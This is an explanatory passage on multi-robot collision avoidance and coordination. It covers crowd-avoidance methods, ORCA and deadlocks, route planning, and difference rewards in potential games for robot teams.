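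The correlation between a group's average cost and the number of pucks it collected was −0.94 when cost included only time and −0.95 when it included only fuel. Such a strong relationship is not very surprising in a nine-minute trial, because avoidance takes time away from collecting. Still, a robot can learn something about the group's performance from its own clock or fuel gauge, without counting pucks at the nest.

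The ranking of the methods changed with the limiting resource and the task. When fuel was the limit, TimeRand and TimeRepel did best in medium-sized groups, although neither had ever ranked first when time was the limit. In a second experiment, the robots had to leave a small room through an exit barely wider than one robot and find an item outside. Noise was again best for small groups, but TimeRand was best for large groups, whereas Repel had been best for large groups in foraging.

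Even at a fixed group size, the best method varied from moment to moment. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave each robot a number that rose by one in every cycle in which it predicted a collision and fell by one in every other cycle. The robot used Noise while the number was low, switched to Aggression above 100, and switched to Repel above 200. This often increased output by more than 20% over the individual methods. In one trial with 25 robots, where Repel was the best single method, the team spent 56% of its time using Noise. A robot far from home had little reason to behave as if it were in the crowd at the entrance. (Later robots learned for themselves which method to use.)

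All of these results come from simulations, though the researchers note that programs written for their simulator can run on a type of physical robot. The exact thresholds of 7 and 17 robots are specific to this floor, and a larger floor or a second nest would change them.

### How much randomness a crowd needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues considered it impractical to calculate the best density for most real settings. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2026) made a related calculation for a simpler case, in which robots travel to goals scattered over the floor instead of sharing one nest.

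Each robot has its own random goal on a square floor with sides of length *L*, and gets a new one when it arrives. Before each short step, it picks a direction from a bell curve centred on the direction of its goal, with a standard deviation of *σ*. If it senses another robot within distance *r* in the 120-degree sector ahead, it stops and keeps picking new directions until one is clear, then drives on.

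When *σ* is zero, the robots head straight for their goals and get stuck in small clusters. A little randomness breaks up the small clusters, but larger and rounder ones remain, and eventually nearly all the robots are in one big jam. Above a critical value of *σ*, even this jam dissolves. The group reaches goals fastest just above the critical value, because any more randomness only makes the trips longer.

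Randomness makes a trip longer by a factor of about *e*^(*σ*²/2). Trips are 13% longer than a straight line at a *σ* of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and 65% longer at 1 radian (57 degrees). More randomness also clears jams faster. Two robots that meet head-on are free once either picks a direction more than 60 degrees off course. By the model's formula, this takes an average of about 14 steps at 0.5 radians and 2 at 1 radian.

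The number of goals that *n* robots reach per second is then approximately

*G* = *n* / (*t*₀ + *C* × *t*ⱼₐₘ), with *t*₀ = 0.3826 *L* *e*^(*σ*²/2) / *v*

Here *t*₀ is the driving time per trip at speed *v*, *C* is the average number of collisions per trip, and *t*ⱼₐₘ is the average time lost per collision. The number 0.3826 comes from the average distance between two random points on the floor.

To find the critical *σ*, Liu and colleagues compare how long a free robot takes to run into a big round jam with how long a robot in the jam takes to escape. At the critical value, the two times are equal. For a 120-degree sector, their equation can be written as

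chance of picking a direction more than 105 degrees off course = 3.22 × (*n r*² / *L*²)^(3/2)

The right-hand side depends only on how crowded the floor is, so doubling both the number of robots and the area of the floor leaves the critical *σ* unchanged. With the settings of the main simulations (*L* = 40 and *r* = 2), the equation gives a critical *σ* of about 0.82 radians for 16 robots, 1.02 for 32 and 1.45 for 64. For 128 robots it gives more than half a turn, and for 256 it has no solution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations fail on very crowded floors, partly because they assume that each collision involves only two robots. The best combination of group size and randomness is in the range where the approximations work.

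They also tested the idea with two-wheeled robots, each 11 centimetres across, whose goals lay in a 1.2-metre square. As in the simulations, the rate of goals reached first rose and then fell as randomness increased, and the peak came at higher levels of randomness on more crowded floors. The test was not fully independent. The robots did not sense one another directly, but relied on an overhead camera to check whether the space in front of each was free and received the result by radio about seven times a second. The researchers also set the speeds and sensing range in the matching simulations from measurements of the real robots.

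Harvard University's *Why Robot Swarms Work Better With a Little Wiggle* concludes that simple local rules are enough to get the job done, which is true on a fairly empty floor. Liu and colleagues also tried robots that drive straight to their goals and turn at random only when blocked. Up to moderate densities, these robots did about as well as a central planner that knew every robot's route, but their best rate was only about 30% of the planner's best rate. Robots with constant randomness reached only about half as many goals as the robots that turned only when blocked. The local rule needs very little computing, however, and the robots that turned only when blocked reached 80 times as many goals per second of computing time as the planner did at its best.

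Every robot in the main model has the same *σ*, but a self-interested robot would have a reason to lower its own. Suppose all the others use a *σ* of 1 radian and one robot always heads straight for its goal. Its trips would be 39% shorter than theirs, by the model's formulas. Each of its head-on jams would last about 3.4 steps instead of 2, since only the other robot would turn away. But it would meet fewer robots per trip, so its total time in jams would hardly change. It would reach more goals by leaving the others to clear the jams. If every robot did the same, they would all get stuck, much as they do at the wide doorway when everyone pushes.

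## Splitting the avoiding move between two robots, from 1998

The foraging robots responded to a predicted collision by backing away, waiting or turning at random. A robot that can measure its neighbours' positions and velocities can instead calculate the smallest change of course that avoids the collision. When two such robots meet, they have to divide this change between them.

The calculation starts from the *velocity obstacle*, which Fiorini and Shiller described in 1998. It is the set of all velocities that would make a robot collide with another robot if the other kept its current velocity. Navigators in ports have used the same geometry since at least 1903.

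Suppose two round robots, A and B, are each 1 metre across. They are 10 metres apart and each drive towards the other at 1 metre per second, with B's line of travel 20 centimetres to the left of A's. Their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart, so this gap is too small and they will collide after about 4.5 seconds.

The geometry is simpler if B stands still and A approaches at their *relative velocity*, which is A's velocity minus B's. With each velocity written as (forward, left) from A's point of view, A has (1, 0), B has (−1, 0), and the relative velocity is (2, 0). It is simpler still if A shrinks to a point and B grows to a disc with a radius of 1 metre. From 10 metres away, the disc extends 5.7 degrees to either side of its centre, which lies 1.1 degrees to A's left. A relative velocity pointing anywhere between 6.9 degrees left and 4.6 degrees right therefore leads to a collision.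 The smallest turn of the relative velocity that avoids one is 4.6 degrees to the right.

### Why two careful robots swing back and forth

If A assumes that B will keep going straight, A has to make the whole change itself. It moves right at 0.16 metres per second, which adds the missing 80 centimetres by the time the robots are side by side. But B makes the same calculation and moves to its own right at the same speed, so they are now on course to pass with 1.8 metres between their centres.

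At the next update, A and B each find that the other is swerving far enough for both of them, so they go back to driving straight. That puts them on a collision course again, so they swerve again, and they keep swinging back and forth as they approach. *Reciprocal velocity obstacles*, which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha introduced in 2008, prevent this by having each robot make half the avoiding move. It takes the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision without any help from the other robot.

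In the example, each robot now moves right at 0.08 metres per second. At the next update, A checks whether it could go straight again. Because B is making only half of the avoiding move, their centres would then pass 60 centimetres apart, which is too close, so A keeps its new course. *NH-TTC* (2019), which presents a collision-avoidance method for a wide range of robots, also splits the move in half and reports significantly smoother paths.

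Splitting the move in half works only if both robots choose the same side to pass on. If A moves to its right while B moves to its left, they head towards the same wall and the gap between their paths stays at 20 centimetres. Van den Berg and colleagues solved this in 2011 with *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, in which both robots calculate the same change in relative velocity and each makes half of it.

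### ORCA step by step

The designer first chooses a time horizon *τ*, here 10 seconds. Let *p* be B's position relative to A, *R* the sum of the two radii and *v* the relative velocity. Then *v* is forbidden if

|*p* − *t v*| < *R* for some time *t* between 0 and *τ*.

The forbidden velocities form a cone with its tip cut off, because velocities in the tip are too slow to cause a collision within the horizon. In the example, the robots may approach each other head-on at a combined speed of up to 0.9 metres per second, since they would need at least 10 seconds to close the 9-metre gap.

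Next, each robot finds *u*, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity to the edge of the forbidden region. Here *u* is (−0.013, −0.160), a very slight slowing and a move to the right. The robot also needs *n*, an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the region at that spot. Here *n* is about (−0.08, −1.00).

A then takes responsibility for half of *u*. If A's current velocity is *v*ᴬ, its permitted new velocities *w* are those for which

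(*w* − (*v*ᴬ + ½*u*)) · *n* ≥ 0,

a formula that *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) gives in nearly the same notation. The permitted velocities fill a half-plane, which is everything on one side of a straight line. In the example, A must move at least 8 centimetres to the right for every metre it drives forward. It may also stand still.

Each neighbour adds another half-plane. Among the velocities that lie in all of them and within its top speed, the robot picks the one nearest to its preferred velocity. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, describe this step as a linear programme, a problem with straight-line constraints that a computer can solve very quickly. (The constraints are linear, although the distance to be minimised is not.)

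With only B to avoid, A chooses (0.994, −0.080), so it hardly slows down. If a third robot on the right limits A's rightward speed to 0.05 metres per second, A can satisfy both half-planes only by slowing to 0.62 metres per second.

B's calculation mirrors A's, so the robots pass on the same side without communicating. But if they meet exactly head-on, the left and right edges of the cone are equally close, and the robots need a convention, such as keeping right.

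### What the guarantee covers

The proof that two obedient robots will miss each other is short. B's half-plane has the same form as A's, but with −*u* and −*n*. If A chooses *w*ᴬ and B chooses *w*ᴮ, adding the two conditions gives

(*w*ᴬ − *w*ᴮ − (*v* + *u*)) · *n* ≥ 0.

This places the new relative velocity on the outer side of a line that touches the forbidden region at *v* + *u*. The region is convex (it has no dents), so it lies entirely on the inner side of the line. The robots therefore cannot collide within the next *τ* seconds if they keep their chosen velocities. Since they recalculate several times a second, they normally renew the guarantee long before it runs out.

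The guarantee assumes that the robots are round, know each other's exact positions, velocities and sizes, can change velocity instantly, and all run ORCA. Real robots need time to speed up and slow down, and many cannot move sideways. Chandra and colleagues mention an extension of ORCA for wheeled robots that have to turn first, but note that safety is harder to prove for robots that control their acceleration rather than their velocity.

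The half-planes must also have at least one velocity in common. In a dense crowd they may have none, and the robot then has to choose the velocity that breaks the constraints least, which isn't guaranteed to avoid a collision. The designer can prevent this by calculating every half-plane as if all the robots were standing still. Stopping is then always permitted, but crowded robots become more likely to stop and stay stopped.

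### When one robot does nothing

A self-interested robot might not make its half of the change. Suppose A keeps driving straight because it knows that B runs ORCA. The table shows the distance between their centres as they pass if both hold the given sideways speeds.

| A moves right at | B moves right at | Distance between centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 1.0 m | They just miss |
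| 0 | 0.08 m/s | 0.6 m | Collision |
| 0 | 0.16 m/s | 1.0 m | They just miss |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 m | Collision |

B keeps recalculating after it makes its half of the change. If it held its course instead, the robots would collide. At the second update, B finds that A is still driving straight, so it makes half of the remaining change and moves right at 0.12 metres per second. Over the next two updates, its speed to the right rises to 0.14 and then 0.15, which is almost the whole change. *NH-TTC* also reports that a robot making half of each correction still reaches a safe course when the other does nothing.

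When A leaves the whole sideways move to B, B's drive lengthens by more than A's shortens. Each robot drives about 5 metres before they pass. Moving 40 centimetres sideways over that distance adds 1.6 centimetres to the drive, while moving 80 centimetres adds 6.4, because the extra distance grows with the square of the sideways move. Compared with an equal split, A saves 1.6 centimetres and B drives an extra 4.8. The equal split gives the smallest total distance.

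On an open floor, then, an owner gains little from cheating and risks a collision if the other robot responds slowly. Cheating is more attractive in a narrow passage, where a robot that gives way may have to wait several seconds.

No one appears to have published an analysis of whether ORCA's equal split is a Nash equilibrium. The nearest result is in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), where each side minimizes its travel time and a collision counts as infinite time. If the robot takes its shortest path and the human takes the shortest path that avoids the robot, neither can do better by changing only its own path, so having one side do all the avoiding is an equilibrium.

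By the same reasoning, the equal split is an equilibrium between robots that commit to fixed courses. If B moves right at 0.08 metres per second whatever happens, A will collide if it does less than its half and waste distance if it does more. Any other split that adds up to 0.16 is also an equilibrium.

The answer changes if the owners choose programs instead of fixed courses. ORCA does whatever part of the avoiding the other robot doesn't do, so the best program to run against it is one that does no avoiding at all. If both owners reason this way, both robots drive straight and collide. As at the narrow doorway, each owner wants the other's robot to yield, and both owners do badly if neither robot does.

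*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes one way to measure who did the avoiding, by giving each side a percentage. In its simulations of a person and a robot meeting head-on, each gets 50% if they share the move equally, and one gets 100% if it does all the avoiding. If neither gives way and they crash, both get 0%. In the example, B would get 100%.

An *influence score* instead measures the effect a robot has on the others. It comes from *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots move through tight spaces. The evaluator removes one robot, runs the simulation again and adds up how much the other robots' control inputs change. B would have driven straight without A, so its input changes by 0.16 metres per second for about five seconds, which gives A an influence of 0.8. B's influence is zero because A would have driven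 exactly the same way without it.

### Unequal shares

The guarantee also holds for unequal splits. If A takes 30% of *u* and B takes 70%, the two conditions still add up to the same result. But the shares have to total at least 100%. If each robot took only 30%, their centres would pass 68 centimetres apart and they would collide.

One reason for unequal shares is that some robots are more agile than others. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that an equal split can require more of a less agile robot than it can physically do, while a more agile one has capacity to spare. Its method gives more of the work to robots that can avoid a collision with the least deviation from their planned motion, then adjusts the shares, where necessary, to what each robot can achieve. If the robots had different owners,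 an owner could benefit by describing its robot as less agile than it is.

A *control barrier function*, the tool in that paper's title, is a number that stays above zero as long as the robots are safe. Chandra and colleagues use the square of the distance between two robots minus the square of the minimum distance. They limit how fast this number may fall, so the robots can approach each other only more and more slowly. For example, with a minimum of 1 metre, two robots 3 metres apart have a value of 8. If the value may fall by at most a tenth of its value per step, it must be at least 7.2 after the next step, so the robots must be at least 2.86 metres apart.

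Designers can also set the shares by preference. In *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (2022), two simulated agents swap places, and each has a "personality" that determines its share of the avoiding move. Agents with the same personality each take half. When the personalities differ, the agent with the looser limit on its motion drives faster.

When a robot meets a person, the robot may reasonably do more than half of the avoiding. The robot in *From Obstacles to Etiquette* does between half and all of it, depending on the angle at which the person approaches. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) treats such a meeting as a game with a shared safety constraint. In the usual equilibrium for these games, both players give the constraint the same weight. The paper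 lets the weights differ and uses a single number, *α*, to control how the responsibility for avoiding is split. It suggests, as future work, that a robot with no feasible move could signal the human to take on more, which would require the human to notice and cooperate.

Robots can also share the burden of avoiding conflicts fairly equally when no rule prescribes a split. *Game theoretic controller synthesis for multi-robot motion planning Part I* (2014) describes a planner called iNash, in which a robot may switch to a better path only if it doesn't conflict with any other robot's current path. In simulations, the robots shared the burden about equally on average. With two methods that ranked robots by ID number, robots with low numbers had shorter paths and reached their goals more often.

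### Safe robots that go nowhere

A rule that prevents collisions does not necessarily get the robots to their destinations. Suppose A and B meet in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, each with its right side against a wall. ORCA requires A to move 8 centimetres to the right for every metre forward, but the wall blocks that move. A can only stand still or back up. Standing still is closer to its preferred velocity, so A stops, and B stops for the same reason. Later updates may let them creep closer, but neither can get past, and neither has a reason to back out.

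This is a *deadlock*, in which robots block one another and none can proceed under its rule. *NH-TTC* reports a milder case in simulation, where a robot using ORCA met two others and tended not to move forward until they had gone around it.

Chandra and colleagues' survey calls the situations that lead to deadlocks *social mini-games*. In a social mini-game, whichever of their preferred paths the robots take, at least two of them would overlap for some stretch of time. A narrow doorway qualifies if two robots want to use it at the same moment and neither has an equally good route elsewhere. Other examples include crossings, hallways and blind corners. These games usually involve two to four robots.

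Symmetry is the main difficulty, as it was for the identical robots at the narrow doorway. The survey's *liveness function* measures it using the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. A value near zero means the robots are competing for the same spot almost symmetrically.

### Breaking the symmetry

The survey sorts the solutions into four families. In *multi-agent path finding*, a planner searches a map for compatible routes, usually for all the robots together. *Optimisation* methods choose each robot's motion subject to safety constraints. The third family is learned policies, which a later section compares with ORCA, and the fourth is a mixed group that includes rules of thumb and evolutionary search.

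Within these families, designers can break a deadlock after it occurs or try to prevent it. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues describe several ways to break one. The simplest is to move each robot at random, as in the crowd experiments described earlier. In their simulations, a controller that did this got two robots through a doorway without collisions or deadlocks, but took them 1.87 metres off their preferred paths on average. Fixed rules such as "keep right" or "rotate clockwise" do better, but many of them do not work with more than three robots. Letting the first to arrive go first is easy to program but can cause long waits when several arrive together. (Auctions for the right of way matter most when the robots have different owners.)

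Their own method prevents the deadlock by changing only the robots' speeds. When the liveness value drops below a threshold, one robot must drive at least twice as fast as the other. The program chooses the smallest combined change that achieves this. For example, if A approaches a doorway at 1.0 metres per second and B at 0.9, A speeds up to 1.16 and B slows to 0.58. A goes through first, and B follows without stopping. In one simulated doorway, two robots without this rule slowed to a halt.

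The researchers also tested the factor of two with small model cars at a doorway. They tried five combinations of speeds, and the cars got through in the three that met the condition and failed in the other two. In a separate simulator, robots that used such speed ratios succeeded in 76% of doorway trials and 96% of crossing trials. The researchers blame the failures on the simulator's learned controllers, which cannot guarantee safety. On real robots, the full method achieved a flow of 2.0 robots per second per metre of door width, about the same as the 2.0 to 2.1 reported for people. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) also detects deadlocks by their symmetry and prevents them with small changes of speed.

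If the robot meets a person who keeps walking at 1.0 metres per second, it has to make the whole change and slow from 0.9 to 0.5. This rule has the same weakness as ORCA, since the robot makes up for whatever the other side does not do. It also gives priority to whichever robot is already faster. In the example, B would have gone first if it had approached at 1.1 metres per second. Owners who wanted priority would have a reason to make their robots hurry towards doorways, just as they would to set the highest aggression level in the corridor contests.

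The survey compares three methods in simulations with two robots. The first combines ORCA with path finding, which takes over when there is a risk of deadlock. The second, IMPC-DR, repeatedly plans a short way ahead and has a fixed rule for deadlocks. The third, CADRL, is a learned policy. All three succeeded in every trial. The table gives the averages for the doorway.

| Method | Change of speed | Deviation from path | Flow rate |
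|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA with path finding | 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| IMPC-DR | 1.96 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| CADRL | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

IMPC-DR kept the robots closest to their paths but changed their speeds the most, while CADRL did the reverse. This trade-off was similar in the hallway and at the crossing. The flow rates are harder to interpret because a more than fiftyfold difference between methods that always succeeded may partly reflect differences in how their programs measure distance.

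### Reserving space on a grid

Robots can also avoid collisions by reserving the space they are about to enter. In 2020, Michael Rubenstein led a study at Northwestern University that used this approach for swarms that arrange themselves into shapes. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Swarming Robots Avoid Collisions, Traffic Jams*, the algorithm divides the floor into a grid, and each robot knows which cell it is in. Each robot communicates with its three or four closest neighbours and moves into a cell only if the cell is free and no other robot is about to enter.

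The researchers tested the algorithm with 1,024 simulated robots and 100 real ones, which formed their shapes in less than a minute, while some earlier approaches could take an hour. Northwestern Engineering calls it the first decentralised algorithm guaranteed to avoid both collisions and deadlocks, although the one-way loop from the 1990s also ruled out both without a central controller, as long as every robot kept moving in time with a shared clock.

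Reservations prevent collisions, but they don't prevent deadlocks by themselves. Two robots that each need to enter the cell the other occupies would wait forever. Forming a shape makes deadlocks easier to avoid, because any robot can fill any place, so two robots that block each other could in principle exchange destinations. Two delivery robots with parcels for different addresses cannot do this. The result is encouraging for warehouses and driverless cars, which Rubenstein suggests as applications, but it does not show that the same guarantee would hold there.

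### Keeping right on the whole route

All of these methods deal with a conflict once the robots are close to each other. Sato and Law (2026), in *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination*, start earlier, when each robot chooses its route. Each robot's planner searches a map of the building for the route with the lowest score, which depends on length, on keeping to the right in hallways and on staying clear of walls. If each metre on the left counts as 1.5 metres, a 20-metre route with 10 metres on the left scores 25, so the planner chooses a 22-metre route that stays on the right.

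The robots combine their routes into a shared network that later robots can reuse. When all the robots keep to the same side, most head-on meetings disappear, and conflicts remain only at a limited number of points where routes cross or merge. A central program then decides when each robot should arrive at these points, using constraints that the robots work out themselves. It solves a *mixed-integer* problem, which combines continuous quantities, such as arrival times, with discrete choices, such as which robot goes first. The size of the problem depends on the number of possible conflicts, not on the number of robots or the length of their routes.

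This brings back the traffic law as a preference, which a robot can override when keeping right would take it too far out of its way. Sato and Law designed the system for moderate-sized fleets in places such as restaurants and airports, and tested it in simulation and on a small group of real robots. A separate program, which reacts to what the robot senses, handles people who step into the way. The system needs a map of the building in advance, and it needs every robot to accept the arrival time it receives. In a building shared by several companies, a robot told to wait at a crossing could arrive early and rely on the others to brake.

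## Writing each robot's reward so that self-interest serves the group, from 1999

Traffic laws and reciprocal avoidance specify how a robot should move when another robot is in its way. A designer can instead choose what each robot tries to maximise and leave the moves to the robots. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center developed this into a general method. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they considered large groups of agents that learn by trial and error with little or no central control. They asked what reward each agent should get so that collective utility is high when every agent pursues its own reward.

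The usual alternative was to model the whole system in detail and tune the parts by hand until they cooperated. Wolpert and Tumer thought such a model would be very hard to build for a large group of learning agents, and that small errors in it, such as about which parts were faulty, could ruin the result. Learning agents can adapt to such problems themselves, as long as their rewards favor behavior that helps the group.

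### Three rewards for a crowded aisle

Suppose six robots carry items to a packing station, and each chooses between a short aisle and a detour. A robot on the detour delivers 3 items an hour, no matter how many others take it. Robots in the aisle slow one another down, so when *k* robots use the aisle, each delivers 12 − 2*k* items an hour.

| Robots in the aisle | Items per robot in the aisle | Items for the whole team | Difference reward in the aisle |
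|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | 13 | −6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The team delivers the most, 28 items, with two robots in the aisle. But if each robot's reward is its own output, a third will join them, because it can deliver 6 items there and only 3 on the detour. A fourth will join too, because it can still deliver 4. A fifth would deliver only 2, so four robots end up in the aisle and the team delivers 22 items.

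These rewards add up exactly to the team's output, but that doesn't guarantee that a robot pursuing its own reward will help the team. Wolpert and Tumer show this with rush-hour traffic. If collective utility is the sum of how well each driver does, anything that helps every driver also helps the group, but each driver can still gain by doing something that slows down the rest.

They therefore use a stricter test. Rewards are *aligned* ("factored" in their terms) if a change by one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises collective utility. Rewards pass this test trivially if every robot receives the team's total. If two robots are already in the aisle, a third would lower its own reward from 28 to 27 by joining them.

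The *difference reward* also passes. It is the collective utility minus what the collective utility would have been without this robot:

*Dᵢ*(*a*) = *U*(*a*) − *U*(*a* without *i*)

Here *a* is the list of all the robots' actions and *U* is collective utility. With three robots in the aisle, the team delivers 27 items. Without one of those three, the other five would deliver 25, so each robot in the aisle has a difference reward of 2. A robot on the detour always has a difference reward of 3. A second robot gains by entering the aisle (6 instead of 3), but a third would lose (2 instead of 3), so the robots settle on the best arrangement, with two in the aisle.

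The proof that this always works takes two lines. If robot *i* switches from *a* to *a′* while the others keep their actions, then

*Dᵢ*(*a′*) − *Dᵢ*(*a*) = [*U*(*a′*) − *U*(*a′* without *i*)] − [*U*(*a*) − *U*(*a* without *i*)]
= *U*(*a′*) − *U*(*a*)

The two "without *i*" terms cancel because *a* and *a′* differ only in what robot *i* does. Whenever a robot gains by changing its own action, the group gains the same amount, which makes the game a *potential game* with *U* as the shared function.

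Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. A robot following this reward can still lower the other robots' rewards. When the second robot enters the aisle, the first one's difference reward drops from 10 to 6, although the team gains 3 items.

### Why the difference reward is easier to learn from

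The team's output and the difference reward are both aligned, but the team's output, though simpler, is a noisier reward. Suppose the company has another hundred robots in a second hall, whose output varies by 50 items from one hour to the next. A robot that correctly enters the aisle as the second one adds 3 items to the company's total. If its reward is that total, the reward may well fall by 40 in the same hour, and the robot would learn that entering was a mistake. The second hall doesn't affect the difference reward, because its output appears in both terms and cancels.

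Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x e*^(−*x*/6) to the group, which peaks at about 2.2 when six agents attend. Like the simple learning robots described earlier, each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for every night and experimented less over time.

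When each agent's reward was an equal share of its night's value, the group did very badly and got worse as the agents learned. This happened because an agent's share, *e*^(−*x*/6), is larger on emptier nights, so the agents have a reason to keep switching until every night has 24 visitors. The whole week is then worth about 3.1, compared with a best possible value of about 13.2.

Agents reached the best outcome with either of the other two rewards, but took much longer with the group's total than with difference rewards. Agents that received the group's total needed 6,500 weeks when all seven nights counted equally, more than 30 times as long, and 1,250 weeks when only one night counted, five times as long. The gap widened as the group grew. An agent could also calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, while the group's total required information about all seven.

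In the best outcome, six nights have six visitors each, and the remaining 132 agents all attend the seventh night, which is worth almost nothing. An agent in the crowd has no reason to switch, because becoming another night's seventh visitor would slightly lower that night's value and give the agent a difference reward of about −0.03.

A designer could remove the noise by basing a robot's reward on its own action alone, for example 5 points for using the aisle and 3 for the detour. A robot would learn quickly from this reward, but all six would enter the aisle and deliver nothing. Wolpert and Tumer show that a reward generally can't be both perfectly aligned and perfectly free of noise from others. They advise putting more weight on alignment as the agents get close to an equilibrium, so that the group doesn't settle into a poor one.

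### Working out what would have happened without a robot

The second term of the difference reward is what the group would have delivered without the robot, and it is easy to get wrong. If three robots in the aisle deliver 27 items in an hour, a programmer might delete one robot's 6 items from the log and subtract the remaining 21 from 27. The result is 6, the robot's own output, so the robots would crowd the aisle again. The error arises because the log still contains the delays that the deleted robot caused. Kaminka makes the same point about swarms, noting that a robot has a physical body and would leave the others unaffected only if it passed straight through them.

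One remedy is to calculate the missing term from a formula for the aisle, as in the table. Another is to delete everything the robot's action affects, including the other robots' deliveries in the aisle. Wolpert and Tumer call this collection the robot's *effect set* and prove that the reward is aligned if the designer removes all of it. The designer then doesn't have to work out what would have happened without the robot. But a larger effect set leaves more of the other robots' behaviour in the reward, which adds noise, so designers may do better to ignore minor effects and accept a slightly misaligned reward.

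Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, tested a rough version on simulated networks. Each router learned where to send its packets, using a crude guess at its effect set. Wolpert and Tumer compared these routers with ideal ones that knew the current load everywhere and sent each packet by the lowest-cost path. The ideal routers had up to 32% higher cost per packet because each ignored the delays it caused to other traffic.

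The same paper gives an example in which a new road makes every journey slower. Six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel time of 83 units. A short link then opens between the routes. The first driver to use it cuts its own time from 83 to 81, but by the paper's formulas it raises the total for all six from 498 to 524. Others follow, and each driver's time eventually settles at 92. With a difference reward, the first driver would stay off the link because taking it would lower its reward by 26. Opening a new aisle in a warehouse could cause the same problem if the robots minimise only their own travel time.

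*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the *aristocrat utility*, a reward that compares an agent's action with the average of its possible actions rather than with the agent's absence. Suppose one other robot is in the aisle. Entering gives a team output of 28 items and the detour gives 25, an average of 26.5, so the robot gets 1.5 for entering and −1.5 for the detour. The gap is 3 items, the same as with the ordinary difference reward. Any baseline will keep the reward aligned if the robot's own choice can't change that baseline.

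In practice, a robot usually has neither a formula for the aisle nor a record of what the other robots delivered. Later researchers approximated the difference reward from the time robots spend on avoidance.

### What a potential game guarantees

A potential game always has a Nash equilibrium in which no robot chooses its action at random. The combination of actions with the highest collective utility is one such equilibrium. No robot can raise its own reward by switching alone, because that would also raise collective utility, which is already at its highest.

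The robots can also find an equilibrium by improving their choices one at a time. Each improvement raises collective utility, so they never return to an earlier combination of choices. Six robots with two options each have only 64 combinations, so the improvements must end. Marden and Shamma (2017) note in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control* that such improvements must also end in some looser kinds of potential game.

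The guarantee depends on the robots deciding one at a time. If all six start on the detour and decide at the same moment, each expects a difference reward of 10 for entering the empty aisle, so they all enter and deliver nothing. Each would then do better on the detour, so they all leave again.

Even when the robots take turns, the equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. Suppose robot A can collect from a north bay with 10 items or an east bay with 9, and robot B can collect from the north bay or a west bay with 1. Two robots in the same bay collect no more than one robot would. If A goes north and B goes west, they collect 11 items. Neither gains by switching alone, because A would collect only 9 items in the east and B would add nothing in the north. But if A went east and B went north, they would collect 19.

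Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that every equilibrium with difference rewards is worth at least half of the best outcome if an extra robot never lowers the group's total and adds less the more robots are already there. The bays meet these conditions, but the crowded aisle doesn't, because a fourth robot there lowers the total.

As with shared rewards, Kaminka overstates the result by writing that the equilibrium of a potential game is the best one. In a 2019 conference paper, Kaminka, Yinon Douchan and Ran Wolf claim only "at least a local optimum", meaning that no robot can improve the result by switching alone.

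Robots can sometimes escape a poor equilibrium if they occasionally choose a worse action. They could choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer's agents used a version of this rule to pick a night. In the poor equilibrium, A would have a 27% chance of going east each time it chooses. Once A is in the east, B can get 10 items in the north instead of 1 in the west, so B almost certainly moves north. A then has almost no chance of going back, because it would add nothing in the north.

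### Games as a way to build a system

Economists normally use game theory to describe people who already have interests. In *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems* (2009), the engineer Jeff Shamma contrasts this with robot design. In his examples of traffic, auctions and voting, an analyst takes the players, their choices and their preferences as given, whereas an engineer designs all three for data routing, mobile sensors and teams of autonomous vehicles.

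Marden and Shamma call this second use of game theory a "prescriptive paradigm" and divide it into two tasks, choosing the agents' rewards and choosing the rule by which they react to one another's decisions. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) adds that game theory is used here only as a set of tools for deriving algorithms with provable performance, and doesn't imply that the agents are egoists. The rewards and the reaction rule can be designed separately, since many learning rules lead to an equilibrium if the rewards make the game a potential game.

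Several tasks for mobile robots fit this scheme. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* treats two of them as potential games or a less strict version of them: getting agents to agree on a common value, such as a meeting point, and spreading mobile sensors over an area. The paper also adapts the learning rules to agents that cannot take every action at every moment, such as a robot that can only move to an adjacent location.

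Difference rewards don't add up to what the team achieves. With two robots in the aisle, they total 24, although the team delivers 28 items. This would be a problem for a firm that pays its workers out of their joint earnings, because the payments have to add up to those earnings. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) argues that the mismatch hardly matters for programmed agents, since nobody has to pay the rewards out.

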